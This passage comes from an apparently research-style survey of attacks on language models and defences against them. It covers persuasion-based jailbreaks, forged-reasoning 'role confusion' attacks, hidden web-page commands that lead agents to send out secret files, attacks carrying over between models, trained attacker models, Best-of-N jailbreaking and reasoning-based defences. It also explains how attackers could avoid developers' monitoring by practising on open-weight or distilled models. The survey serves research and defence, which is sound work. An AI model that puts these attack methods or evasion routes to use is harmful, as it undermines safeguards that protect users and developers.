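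A second control used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker, with the same instructions, on ten of the requests. Only four of 900 replies, or 0.4%, got the top score, so a list of persuasive tactics is evidently not enough without the skill to use it. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential, but the average harm scores make this less clear. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.89 as an attacker, compared with 0.55 for the reasoning model Qwen3 235B over the full set of requests. Qwen3 may have failed because it tended to reveal its tactics, which would fit Meincke and Shapiro's observation that persuasion backfires when a model detects it.

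The researchers also tried giving a reasoning model only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target. The model did not seem able to succeed. That could mean the suggested tactics were crucial, but the brief instruction also lacked the advice about pacing the conversation and handling refusals. No test removed the flattery and pretexts while keeping the planning and the ten-turn conversation. The study therefore shows that a reasoning model with good instructions can get many other models to commit serious violations, but it doesn't measure how much of that success came from persuasion.

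### Social skill and search

If persuasion matters, models that understand people should be better attackers. The study behind the capability curve offers some support for this: attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social science than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers use psychological insight, and they want developers to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

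The exam results are only limited evidence that persuasion makes attacks succeed. A multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion, and all the correlations were high, because a more capable model does better in nearly every subject. The social-science questions may also depend more on skill with language, which would help an attacker write any kind of prompt.

The same study compared attack methods with an equal number of queries. PAIR and TAP, which revise their messages in response to the target's replies, did better overall than PAP. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam got a similar result when they limited PAP to logical appeal, its most effective technique in earlier work. PAIR beat this version of PAP by 14 to 53 points on four of the six models and roughly tied with it on the other two.

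PAIR's instructions also recommend persuasive tactics, so this comparison is between persuasion with feedback and persuasion without it. Feedback evidently helps a great deal, but we can't tell from this comparison how PAIR would do if its messages contained no persuasion.

Panfilov and colleagues used a version of PAP that differs from the original. Their ranking changed on the hardest targets, where PAP and Crescendo did better than PAIR and TAP. Those targets are the most relevant to a developer, so the overall ranking may understate the value of persuasion against a well-defended model.

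Other attackers were freer to choose their methods, and not all of them settled on persuasion. The coding agent that Gautam and colleagues built relied almost entirely on non-persuasive techniques against its hardest targets, while the attackers that Burzyński and colleagues trained came to use expert roles and academic pretexts. How well persuasion works probably depends on what the target has already learned to resist.

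### Forged reasoning

The clearest evidence against persuasion as the reason attacks succeed is an attack that works almost as well with an absurd argument as with a plausible one. A language model receives everything as a single stream of text, in which tags mark the source of each part, such as the user, a web page or the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had a language model write text that sounded like the target model's private reasoning and concluded that the request was acceptable. They put this text in an ordinary user message. GPT-Red's fake-reasoning attacks exploit the same role confusion.

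The researchers tested the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests, using one message per request and no revisions. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, success exceeded 80% on o4-mini and two open-weight models, and ranged from 17% to 52% on three versions of GPT-5. The method also worked on agents that read a web page containing a hidden command to send out a secret file. The command alone rarely succeeded on most of the models, but adding forged reasoning raised success to 56–70%.

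Ye and colleagues then changed the argument and the style separately. When they replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the color of the user's shirt, the success rate fell only from 63% to 60%. When they kept the argument but removed phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, the rate fell from 61% to 10%. A person weighing the argument would have been affected more by the absurd justifications than by the change in phrasing. The remaining 10% is slightly above the rate for plain requests, so the argument may have contributed something, but the style contributed far more.

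To find out why, the researchers built "role probes", simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text placed inside different tags, so the probes could learn only how the tags change that activity. When applied to the attacks, the probes gave forged reasoning an average 79% probability of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Rewording the forgery cut its probability to 29%.

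The probe's reading also predicted which attacks would work before the model began its reply. Among 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group that looked least like the model's own reasoning to 90% in the group that looked most like it. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary injections when they placed one fixed command inside 212 framings. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Framings that simply declared the text to be from the user were among those that shifted the reading most.

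Ye and colleagues call this "role confusion", meaning that the model gives text the authority of a trusted source because it sounds like that source. The success of their forged-reasoning attack shows that a readable message full of reasons can work because of something other than those reasons, so reading successful attacks is a poor way to find out why they worked. But they designed the attack to exploit role confusion, so its success doesn't show that most persuasive attacks work this way. The probes have also covered only four open models, with about 20 to 120 billion parameters.

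The distinction between forged reasoning and persuasion matters for defense. The software around a model can identify whether text came from the user, a web page or the model itself, so a developer can in principle make the model treat the text according to its source. But software can't verify an anonymous user's claim to be a nurse. Forged reasoning could still be called a kind of persuasion, since it relies more on looking official than on argument, as a con artist with a false badge does.

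GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's fake-reasoning attacks, so a specific repair has worked on at least one version of the problem. Ye and colleagues doubt that such repairs will last, arguing that current defenses mostly train a model to recognize known attacks, so each new imitation needs its own fix. A model trained to discount anything that sounds like reasoning may also start to discount its own, which would make it less capable and its written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. They would prefer a model that internally represents the true source of text, but nobody has yet shown how to build one that withstands adaptive attacks.

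### An experiment that would settle it

No study has yet measured what persuasion adds inside a full search. To do so, a researcher could give one attacker model the same goals, the same target and the same query budget under four conditions:

| | Attacker sees the replies | Attacker doesn't see the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion allowed | A | B |
| Persuasion stripped out | C | D |

The effect of persuasion on a search with feedback is the success rate in condition A, which has both, minus the rate in C, which has only feedback. Subtracting the rate in B, which has only persuasion, from the rate in A gives the effect of feedback on a persuasive attack. In C and D, the conditions without persuasion, the attacker could still reword, encode or divide up the request, but a checking program would replace any reasons, claimed identities, praise or pressure with neutral text of about the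 same length. Forged reasoning and false labels would need their own conditions, or they would inflate the apparent effect of persuasion.

The attacker in C would have to know about the restriction from the start. If the researcher instead deleted the persuasive sentences from finished attacks, the rest would often fail because the attacker had built it around them, and persuasion would look more important than it is. The goals should include requests that the target almost always refuses. Comparing the number of queries needed to succeed on half the goals would also be better than comparing success rates alone, since a large budget could push the success rates in both A and C close to 100%.

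The researcher would then repeat the experiment with stronger attackers. If persuasion adds more as the attacker's social skill improves, developers should expect the problem to grow with each generation of models. If C keeps up with A, developers would gain more from limiting repeated attempts and fixing the tricks the search finds.

The hardest part would be deciding what counts as persuasion. A request framed as a homework problem makes no explicit argument, but the framing implies a reason to answer. The same problem arose in the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues, where several controls cast the model as a chemistry student. People would have to check a sample of the messages stripped of persuasion, and the researcher would probably have to report results under both a strict and a loose definition.

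## Whether attacks carry over from one model to another

A company can count and limit someone's attempts only on its own system. An attacker who practices elsewhere may need just a few messages once they reach the real target, too few for account bans to matter much. How well this works depends on transfer, which is whether an attack developed against one model also succeeds against another.

Someone can practice on an open-weight model without being monitored, then turn to a company's chatbot. They could send the chatbot the exact message that worked in practice, which gives the company almost nothing to notice. They could have an attacker model that learned from the practice write new messages, which takes at least a few tries. Or they could reuse only a method, such as PAIR's loop of writing, scoring and revising, and restart the search. Unless they have the chatbot's parameters, that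 search has to run on the company's system, where monitoring has its best chance of catching it.

### Reusing a finished prompt

Concern about reusable attack prompts dates from 2023, when Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They ran it on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested the resulting strings on closed models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the strings succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. The strings were gibberish, and the target models are long out of date.

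The best recent data on readable prompts come from Dziemian and colleagues, who replayed 2,679 successful attacks after their public competition. Attacks that had succeeded against a well-defended model worked on nearly every other model, but those that had succeeded only against a weak model seldom worked on stronger ones.

| Model the attacks had originally broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
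|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked about as reliably on other companies' models as on Opus itself, because attacks often failed when tried again, even on the model they were written for. This comparison includes only 44 attacks. Contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which probably makes the prompts look more portable than they otherwise would.

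An attacker practicing at home usually has a weaker model to practice on than the one they want to break. Against Opus 4.5, the full set of attacks succeeded about 67 times, or 2.5% of the time. At least 22 of those successes came from the 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus, so the success rate for attacks that first broke other models was at most 1.7%. At that rate, if tries were independent, an attacker would need about 40 tries for an even chance of success. At the 0.5% success rate of people attacking Opus directly, it would take about 140. Practicing on another model therefore helps, but it still leaves dozens of failed attempts that a company could notice.

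When an early GPT-Red trained against nine models, its attacks on one often failed on the others. This is weak evidence about prompts in general, because training against several models had encouraged GPT-Red to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues also collected attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on versions of GPT it had not trained against, up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. This fits the pattern in the competition, and it means that a company still running an older model is exposed to the attacks people develop against newer ones.

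Some kinds of prompt carry over much better than others. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed attacks that people had written against other models on two unrelated open models, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B. Fake conversation turns and forged tool calls worked 10–30% of the time and accounted for at least 90% of all successes on both models, while encodings and other disguises worked about 0.4% of the time. In the competition data, forged tool calls, forged formatting and fake messages also carried over best, at around 30%. A large part of what carries over is therefore role confusion rather than persuasion. In role confusion, which Ye and colleagues described, a model trusts text because of what it looks like.

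But persuasive framing can also carry over from one model to another. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the whole task as a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes in wording, this template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Finished prompts are also fairly easy to stop. The scenario in the *CounterSteer* experiment included two short warnings about instructions in untrusted text. Replayed attacks worked 7.0% of the time with the warnings and 25.4% without them. Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker who can revise its messages gets past reminders like these nearly every time. A prompt written in advance can't be revised, so simple defenses that fail against a live search still give some protection against replays.

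### Why one prompt works on several models

Two companies' models could fail on the same prompt because they process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), using 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. They collected ten replies to each prompt from every model and had a judge score each reply from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average score of the ten replies, and the jailbreak succeeds if any reply scores at least 0.5.

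To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal activity at the end of each one. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others that produced the most similar activity in that model, its "nearest neighbors". The similarity of two models is then

similarity = neighbor pairs found in both models / neighbor pairs found in either model.

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbors of every prompt, their combined lists contain 150 distinct neighbors, so the similarity is 50/150, or one third. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

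The researchers then checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was good for every pair of very similar models but ranged from good to poor for dissimilar pairs. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, prediction improved fairly steadily with similarity.

A correlation like this could arise because similar models tend to have had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, a process called distillation. They did this with three pairs from different families, mixing in some of the imitating model's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked more often on the model it had imitated, including new attacks that the researchers developed using the imitator's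 parameters.

An attacker could build a practice model by sending a company tens of thousands of ordinary questions. Monitoring could miss this because a safety classifier would have no reason to flag any of them. The largest model the researchers imitated had only 27 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well a small imitation of a frontier model would work for this purpose.

Attacks carry over from Claude Opus 4.5 to Qwen3 VL, but not from Qwen3 VL to Opus. Similarity between the models can't fully explain this, because it is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which hides any such difference. Attack strength probably explains much of it. A prompt has to be strong to get past a heavily trained model, but a weaker one may work on a poorly defended model.

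### Reusing a trained attacker

Panfilov and colleagues warn that trained attackers often do poorly on newer targets. Their evidence dates from 2024 and early 2025, but OpenAI also found signs of the same problem in controlled experiments with a single defender.

Training an attacker against several models helps its attacks carry over to others. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes an attacker that learns to steer a target model over a conversation. After training against gpt-oss-20b alone, it succeeded about 80% of the time on models from the same family and 72% on others. After training against both gpt-oss and Llama models, it succeeded 90% of the time on Qwen models, which it hadn't trained against. The 72% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because Qwen models may just be easier to attack. The attacker trained against gpt-oss alone already did well on a Qwen model and worse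 on a Llama one.

GPT-Red, which trained against many models, also succeeded in unfamiliar set-ups such as the vending-machine agent. But it could practice on the target or a simulation each time, so the results show that its skill at probing carries over to new systems and leave open whether it could succeed without probing first. All the named models in its published results are OpenAI's.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, an openly downloadable model with 4 billion parameters. Training it directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra achieved nothing because of the sparse-reward problem. Yin and colleagues set up a ladder of existing models available to ordinary customers, rather than the weakened copies that Burzyński and colleagues used. The ladder started with GPT-5 nano, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna and then GPT-5.6 Terra.

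The attacker could progress to a stronger model only if it already had some success against that model. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 nano with the weaker GPT-4o mini, the attacker's success on Luna within ten tries fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. When they skipped Luna, success on Terra fell from 45.0% to 1.6%. Skill learned on a weak model was therefore nearly useless against a much stronger one, as were finished prompts from weak models in the competition.

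Skill learned on a strong model transferred much better to other models. The researchers kept the attacker's parameters fixed after the Terra stage and tested it on six models it had never seen. It had trained only on tasks involving GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the other two columns below also show how it did on unfamiliar tasks.

| Target (success within ten tries) | GitHub tasks | Daily-life tasks | Shopping tasks |
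|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, the last model in training | 58.3% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80.0% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 46.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 43.9% | 20.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.4% | 97.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained to resist injections | 80.0% | 97.5% | 82.8% |

Before training, the same attacker had a success rate of zero against five of these six models and 0.2% against Muse Spark. A standard injection text failed every time against all but the Qwen model. The GPT-6 Luna result is especially bad for OpenAI, whose own tests found that Luna resisted about 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Yin and colleagues' attacker, which is much smaller than GPT-Red and never trained against Luna, succeeded against it on 21.4% of single tries, though on different tasks.

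The attacker remained largely effective against a newer version of the model. After some extra training against Muse Spark 1.2, its overall success rate within ten tries rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3, which it described as more resistant to prompt injection, but the same attacker still succeeded 73.9% of the time. Success declined, as Panfilov and colleagues had warned, but only by a small amount.

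Yin and colleagues left out the hardest targets. They tested no Claude model and neither of OpenAI's flagships, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. They also tested only prompt injection, and an attacker that has learned to plant instructions in a web page might be bad at persuading a chatbot to answer a dangerous question.

A company that monitors its own models may not see an attacker training against another company's. Nearly all of the attacker's failed attempts went to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI might have noticed the training. By the time the attacker reached Google's or Meta's models, it often needed ten tries or fewer, so those companies would have seen little of the search even though their models were also at risk.

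### Reusing a method

A method contains nothing specific to any model, so it ought to carry over most easily. *Claudini* provides an unusually clean test. Its coding agents developed their methods by looking for a short string that would make a model output ten randomly chosen words or word fragments, not by attacking anything. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the agents could improve only by getting better at searching. They practiced on three small models: Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma.

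The researchers then used the best methods for prompt injection against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks, to try to make it output the single word "Hacked". On the 70-billion-parameter version, the top methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best older method succeeded on 82%, after a program had automatically tuned its settings. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the top two methods reached 92% and 84%.

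Only the search procedure carried over. The program computed a new string for every attack using SecAlign's own gradients, which required access to the model's parameters. The strings were gibberish, so the result is not evidence about persuasion, and it is most relevant to open-weight models, whose parameters are available to every attacker.

The agents mostly combined published methods and adjusted their settings. With 33 earlier methods available, the best agent reduced its error on the training strings to 0.12. With only Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the same agent got no lower than 2.12. Even if a developer trains a model to resist particular prompts, the published methods remain available, and later agents can combine them with new ones.

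Persuasive methods carry over as well, though less evenly. The four attacks that Panfilov and colleagues used all date from 2023 or 2024, but together they worked on many later models. The researchers note that some tricks people discovered, such as asking about a harmful act in the past tense or splitting a request into pieces, also work on many models. Hagendorff and colleagues' single set of instructions worked on most of their targets but hardly at all on Claude 4 Sonnet. PAIR did far worse in Wen and colleagues' tests on mostly recent models than it had against Vicuna in 2023.

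### A test across developers

Search methods have carried over best so far. PAIR still works on some models released three years after it, and no finished prompt or trained attacker has been shown to last as long. But a method is the least useful of the three to an attacker who wants to avoid notice, because using it on a closed model requires repeated attempts on that model. Trained attackers like Yin and colleagues' are probably the greater concern for companies that rely on spotting such attempts, but the evidence for them is recent and comes mainly from one study of one kind of attack.

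A fair comparison of the three would give each the same goals, targets and number of tries. It should measure how many tries on the target each needs to succeed on half the goals, since those are the tries a company can see.

| What the attacker brings | What it may do on the new target |
|---|---|
| Prompts that broke other developers' models | Send them unchanged |
| An attacker trained on other developers' models | Write new prompts, with no further training |
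| An untrained attacker with a written method | Search from the beginning |
| An untrained attacker with only the goal | Try whatever it likes, as a baseline |

The test should leave out one developer at a time. If the targets are Google's models, the attacker should use nothing that has had contact with a Google model. Otherwise, an attack might succeed because two models from the same company share training. The researchers should also fix the prompts and the attacker before the target's release, so that nobody can tailor them to it. And they should rerun each prompt on the model it originally broke. If a prompt no longer works there, it was unreliable, and its failure on other models isn't evidence about transfer.

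If the trained attacker needed only a handful of tries on another company's best model, limits on accounts would offer little protection, and companies would have reason to warn each other about suspicious training runs. If it needed nearly as many tries as the untrained attacker with a method, each company's own monitoring would be much more useful.

Gray Swan's competitions already provide much of what the test requires, including models from many developers and new scenarios each round. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a further contest, lasting three weeks and offering large prizes, that covers agents in the software that companies actually deploy. Access to the data is a bigger obstacle. After the first competition, the organizers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. They shared the complete set only with the UK AI Security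 Institute and its US counterpart, so for now those two institutes are best placed to run the comparison.

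## How attack and defense effort trade off as both grow

Attackers and developers can both expect to have more computation next year, and it isn't obvious which side that helps. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied the same problem for armies, missiles and hacking. They argue that as both sides invest more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later.

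Their model of software flaws comes closest to the case of language models. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, one unit of effort finds one flaw, and the defender repairs everything it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed. If A and D are the two efforts, up to 100 each, the expected number of usable flaws is

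A × (100 − D) / 100.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Above an effort level of 50, the attacker mostly finds flaws that the defender has already repaired.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a full defense at any point stops an attack there. Second, at low spending, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Third, the attacker gains something from success at any single point. Fourth, with enough spending, the defender can cover every point. They doubt that missile defense meets the fourth condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor has a fixed chance of missing, doubling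 the missiles on both sides doubles the number that get through, so more spending on both sides always helps the attacker.

Language models clearly have gaps, and an attacker often needs only one successful message. A model also resists most attacks of a kind it has trained on, as GPT-5.6 did with fake reasoning. It is doubtful that defenses can cover every attack, because the number of possible messages is unlimited, unlike the number of flaws in a program. Developers have to hope that the messages fall into a manageable number of kinds, or restrict the defense to a narrow subject, as Anthropic did with its weapons classifiers. Comparing these gaps to software flaws also assumes that no new ones appear during the search, but GPT-6.2 Astra lost some of its predecessor's resistance.

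In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. That could help developers, since they and their attackers search with similar language models. But people in Gray Swan's competitions kept finding attacks that GPT-Red had missed, so the overlap is far from complete. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave social engineering, the human counterpart of a persuasive attack, for future work.

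### Training against attacks

Howe and colleagues measured this trade-off on real models, but not for persuasive attacks. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the models were classifiers, which sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Even a tiny model can do this well, and a program can check whether an attack changed the answer. One other task tested whether chat models would refuse harmful requests.

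All three attacks added a short string of tokens to the text. One chose the tokens at random, one used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and the third, BEAST, built the string one token at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

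Size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. Before adversarial training, the largest Pythia model was much harder to attack than the smallest when classifying movie reviews. But when classifying spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on training, with a separate line for each model size. If a line has slope s on these logarithmic axes, then

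attack computation needed ∝ (training computation)^s.

Every slope in their main plot is below 1, so if both sides double their computation, the attacker's success rate rises. Suppose the slope is 0.5. A fourfold increase in training computation then only doubles the computation an attacker needs. If attackers double their computation every year, the developer has to quadruple its training computation every year to hold the success rate steady. After five years, attackers would be using 32 times as much computation as at the start, and the developer would need 1,024 times as much.

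Larger models might still give the defender the advantage, because their lines sit higher and further to the left on the plot. Suppose the slope stays at 0.5, but each time the developer quadruples its training computation, it also moves to a larger model that takes twice as much computation to attack for the same amount of training. The attacker then needs 2 × 2 = 4 times as much computation, so attack and defense computation grow equally fast. If model size gave a bigger advantage, the attacker's computation would have to grow faster than the defender's. Howe and colleagues think this could happen if the trend in their plot continues, but they have not shown that it does.

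Some of larger models' advantage may come from the compute needed to run them, since the attacks query the model repeatedly. Before adversarial training, Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number of attack steps to break. But an outsider attacking a company's chatbot pays the company's price per query, which may not rise in proportion to the model's size.

The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. Models trained against Greedy Coordinate Gradient also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that likewise puts its string at the end of the text. When the researchers moved the string to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model of any size reliably resisted. (They ran this last test only once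 per model because it was expensive.)

These attacks add strings of tokens that give the target no reason to do anything, so none of them is persuasive. Most of the targets also can't hold a conversation. If moving a string to the start of a prompt defeats the training, replacing it with a plausible story probably would too. The slope for training against persuasive attacks could be better or worse than the ones Howe and colleagues found. They note that more efficient ways of generating training attacks might improve the slope for defenders.

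### More tries for the attacker

A developer does most of a model's training before release, but an attacker can keep trying afterwards. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the capitalization, letter order and spelling of a harmful request, sending new versions until one worked. Within 10,000 tries per request, they succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, 100 tries were enough for 50% of requests and cost about $9. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand, but they counted incomplete answers as successes.

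Success rose predictably with the number of tries, N. On most models it followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of requests not yet broken, so that share shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in tries. Using results from the first 1,000 tries on text, Hughes and colleagues predicted the ASR after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

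The power law comes from the mix of easy and very hard requests that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* describes. Suppose half of all requests have a 10% chance of success per try, a quarter have a 1% chance, an eighth have a 0.1% chance, and so on. The first few dozen tries break nearly all the easiest requests, but the next group, which is half the size, takes about ten times as many. Although each group on its own falls quickly, a harder one always remains, so the total share still unbroken falls more slowly, from 65% after 10 tries to 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000.

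Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law because it had no long tail of very hard requests to slow the attacker down. Every request in the test worked on that model within the permitted number of tries.

The power law describes an attacker who wants as many of the requests answered as possible. An attacker who needs only one answer, no matter which, can choose the easiest request, but one who needs a particular hard request answered may fail even after thousands of tries. A developer could therefore greatly lower its model's average attack success rate (ASR) by blocking the easy requests without doing anything about the dangerous ones.

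Forecasts based on the power law may also be too favorable to the defender. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent isn't constant and that the unbroken share falls faster as the number of tries grows. His five-parameter model uses up to 100 tries to predict success after 10,000. He tested it only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. It doesn't cover attackers such as PAIR that revise their messages after a refusal. But his argument fits one detail of the older study by Hughes and colleagues, whose forecasts tended to be too low where the final ASR was high.

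*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compares random letter changes, which aren't persuasion, with an attacker that comes closer to it. This attacker, Jailbreak-R1, is a reasoning model trained to rewrite harmful requests using a variety of strategies. According to one of the study's two judges, random letter changes failed on 24% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini after 200 tries and 11% after 1,000. Jailbreak-R1 failed on 5.4% after 200 tries and 1.6% after 1,000. The additional tries therefore reduced failures by about 54% for random letter changes and 70% for Jailbreak-R1.

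Which of two attacks works better can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. On the same model, random letter changes did worse on the first try than a method that adds learned strings to the prompt, but better by the 15th. Hughes and colleagues also found that combining methods can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Reaching 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 6,000 tries with random changes alone, but 274 when they first filled the prompt with examples of a model complying.

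Newer measurements show the same diminishing returns on current models, though they concern prompt injection. The table compares reported results with what the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N would give if every case were equally hard. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures from the benchmark results that Schneier quotes.

| Model | One try | More tries | If all cases were equally hard |
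|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |

In some settings, agents evidently withstand many attacks, and the setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while 57.1% of attacks on its use of a screen succeeded within 200 tries, even with safeguards on.

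Tries count as separate only if they differ. If an attacker resends the same prompt to a model that always gives the same reply, 100 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of tries. The result is near 1 when the tries differ. Attackers that learn from the replies, as GPT-Red does, gain even more from extra queries.

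### More reasoning for the defender

Defenders can also use more computation when a model runs, by letting it reason longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied only the amount of reasoning requested and did not train the models against the attacks.

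In one set of tasks, the target model had to solve a math problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the target answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. One attacker was a language model working in a loop like PAIR's, with up to 25 tries and no prescribed strategy. More tries helped the attacker, but for any fixed number of tries, its success rate fell toward zero as the target reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also defeated most instructions planted in web pages.

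On harmful requests, the same kind of attacker usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the target reasoned. It often removed any sign of bad intent and asked for general information with both good and bad uses. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the scoring and the model's rules, since an answer could count as a success for the attacker without breaking any rule. That may be a fair account of their results, but it is a problem for defense against persuasion. A persuasive attacker looks for cases where the rules are unclear, and more time to think doesn't help a model if the rules don't settle what it should do.

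The most relevant evidence on persuasion comes from 40 human testers, who attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. Longer reasoning about doubled the average number of attempts per success, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were nearly the same, at 15.6 to 16.8. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The averages are rough because there were only 20 successes per level. The levels are also labeled only 1 to 5, so the results don't show how much extra computation it took to double the attempts.

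Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a "think less" prompt that shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made attacks more likely to succeed, though it worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also generally succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where a model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in an unproductive line of thought, which they call "nerd sniping". Developers can watch for suspiciously short or long reasoning, but they can't assume that asking for more reasoning will make every answer safer.

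Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden from the attacker. If the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can read everything it writes. Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection, since the tools a model uses while reasoning can still expose it to attack, and some attacks extract hidden reasoning.

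*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust. It attributes this to models being able to apply their safety rules only to attacks that resemble something in their training. If that's right, a developer that cut back on adversarial training would also get less benefit from longer reasoning.

Recent figures for Anthropic's browser agent don't show that reasoning helps it resist attacks. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% with reasoning on. With safeguards on and reasoning off, the rate was zero, which is only slightly lower. For the next model, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The true rate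 for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2% at the 95% confidence level, and a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how often an attacker with a larger budget would succeed.

### Who pays, and how often

Computation costs the two sides money at different times. A developer pays for adversarial training once per model, however many people use it. It pays for longer reasoning and filters on every query, nearly all of which come from people who aren't attacking. An attacker pays only for the targets it wants to break. In symbols,

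defender's cost = training + (extra cost per query × all queries),

attacker's cost = cost per try × tries per goal × number of goals.

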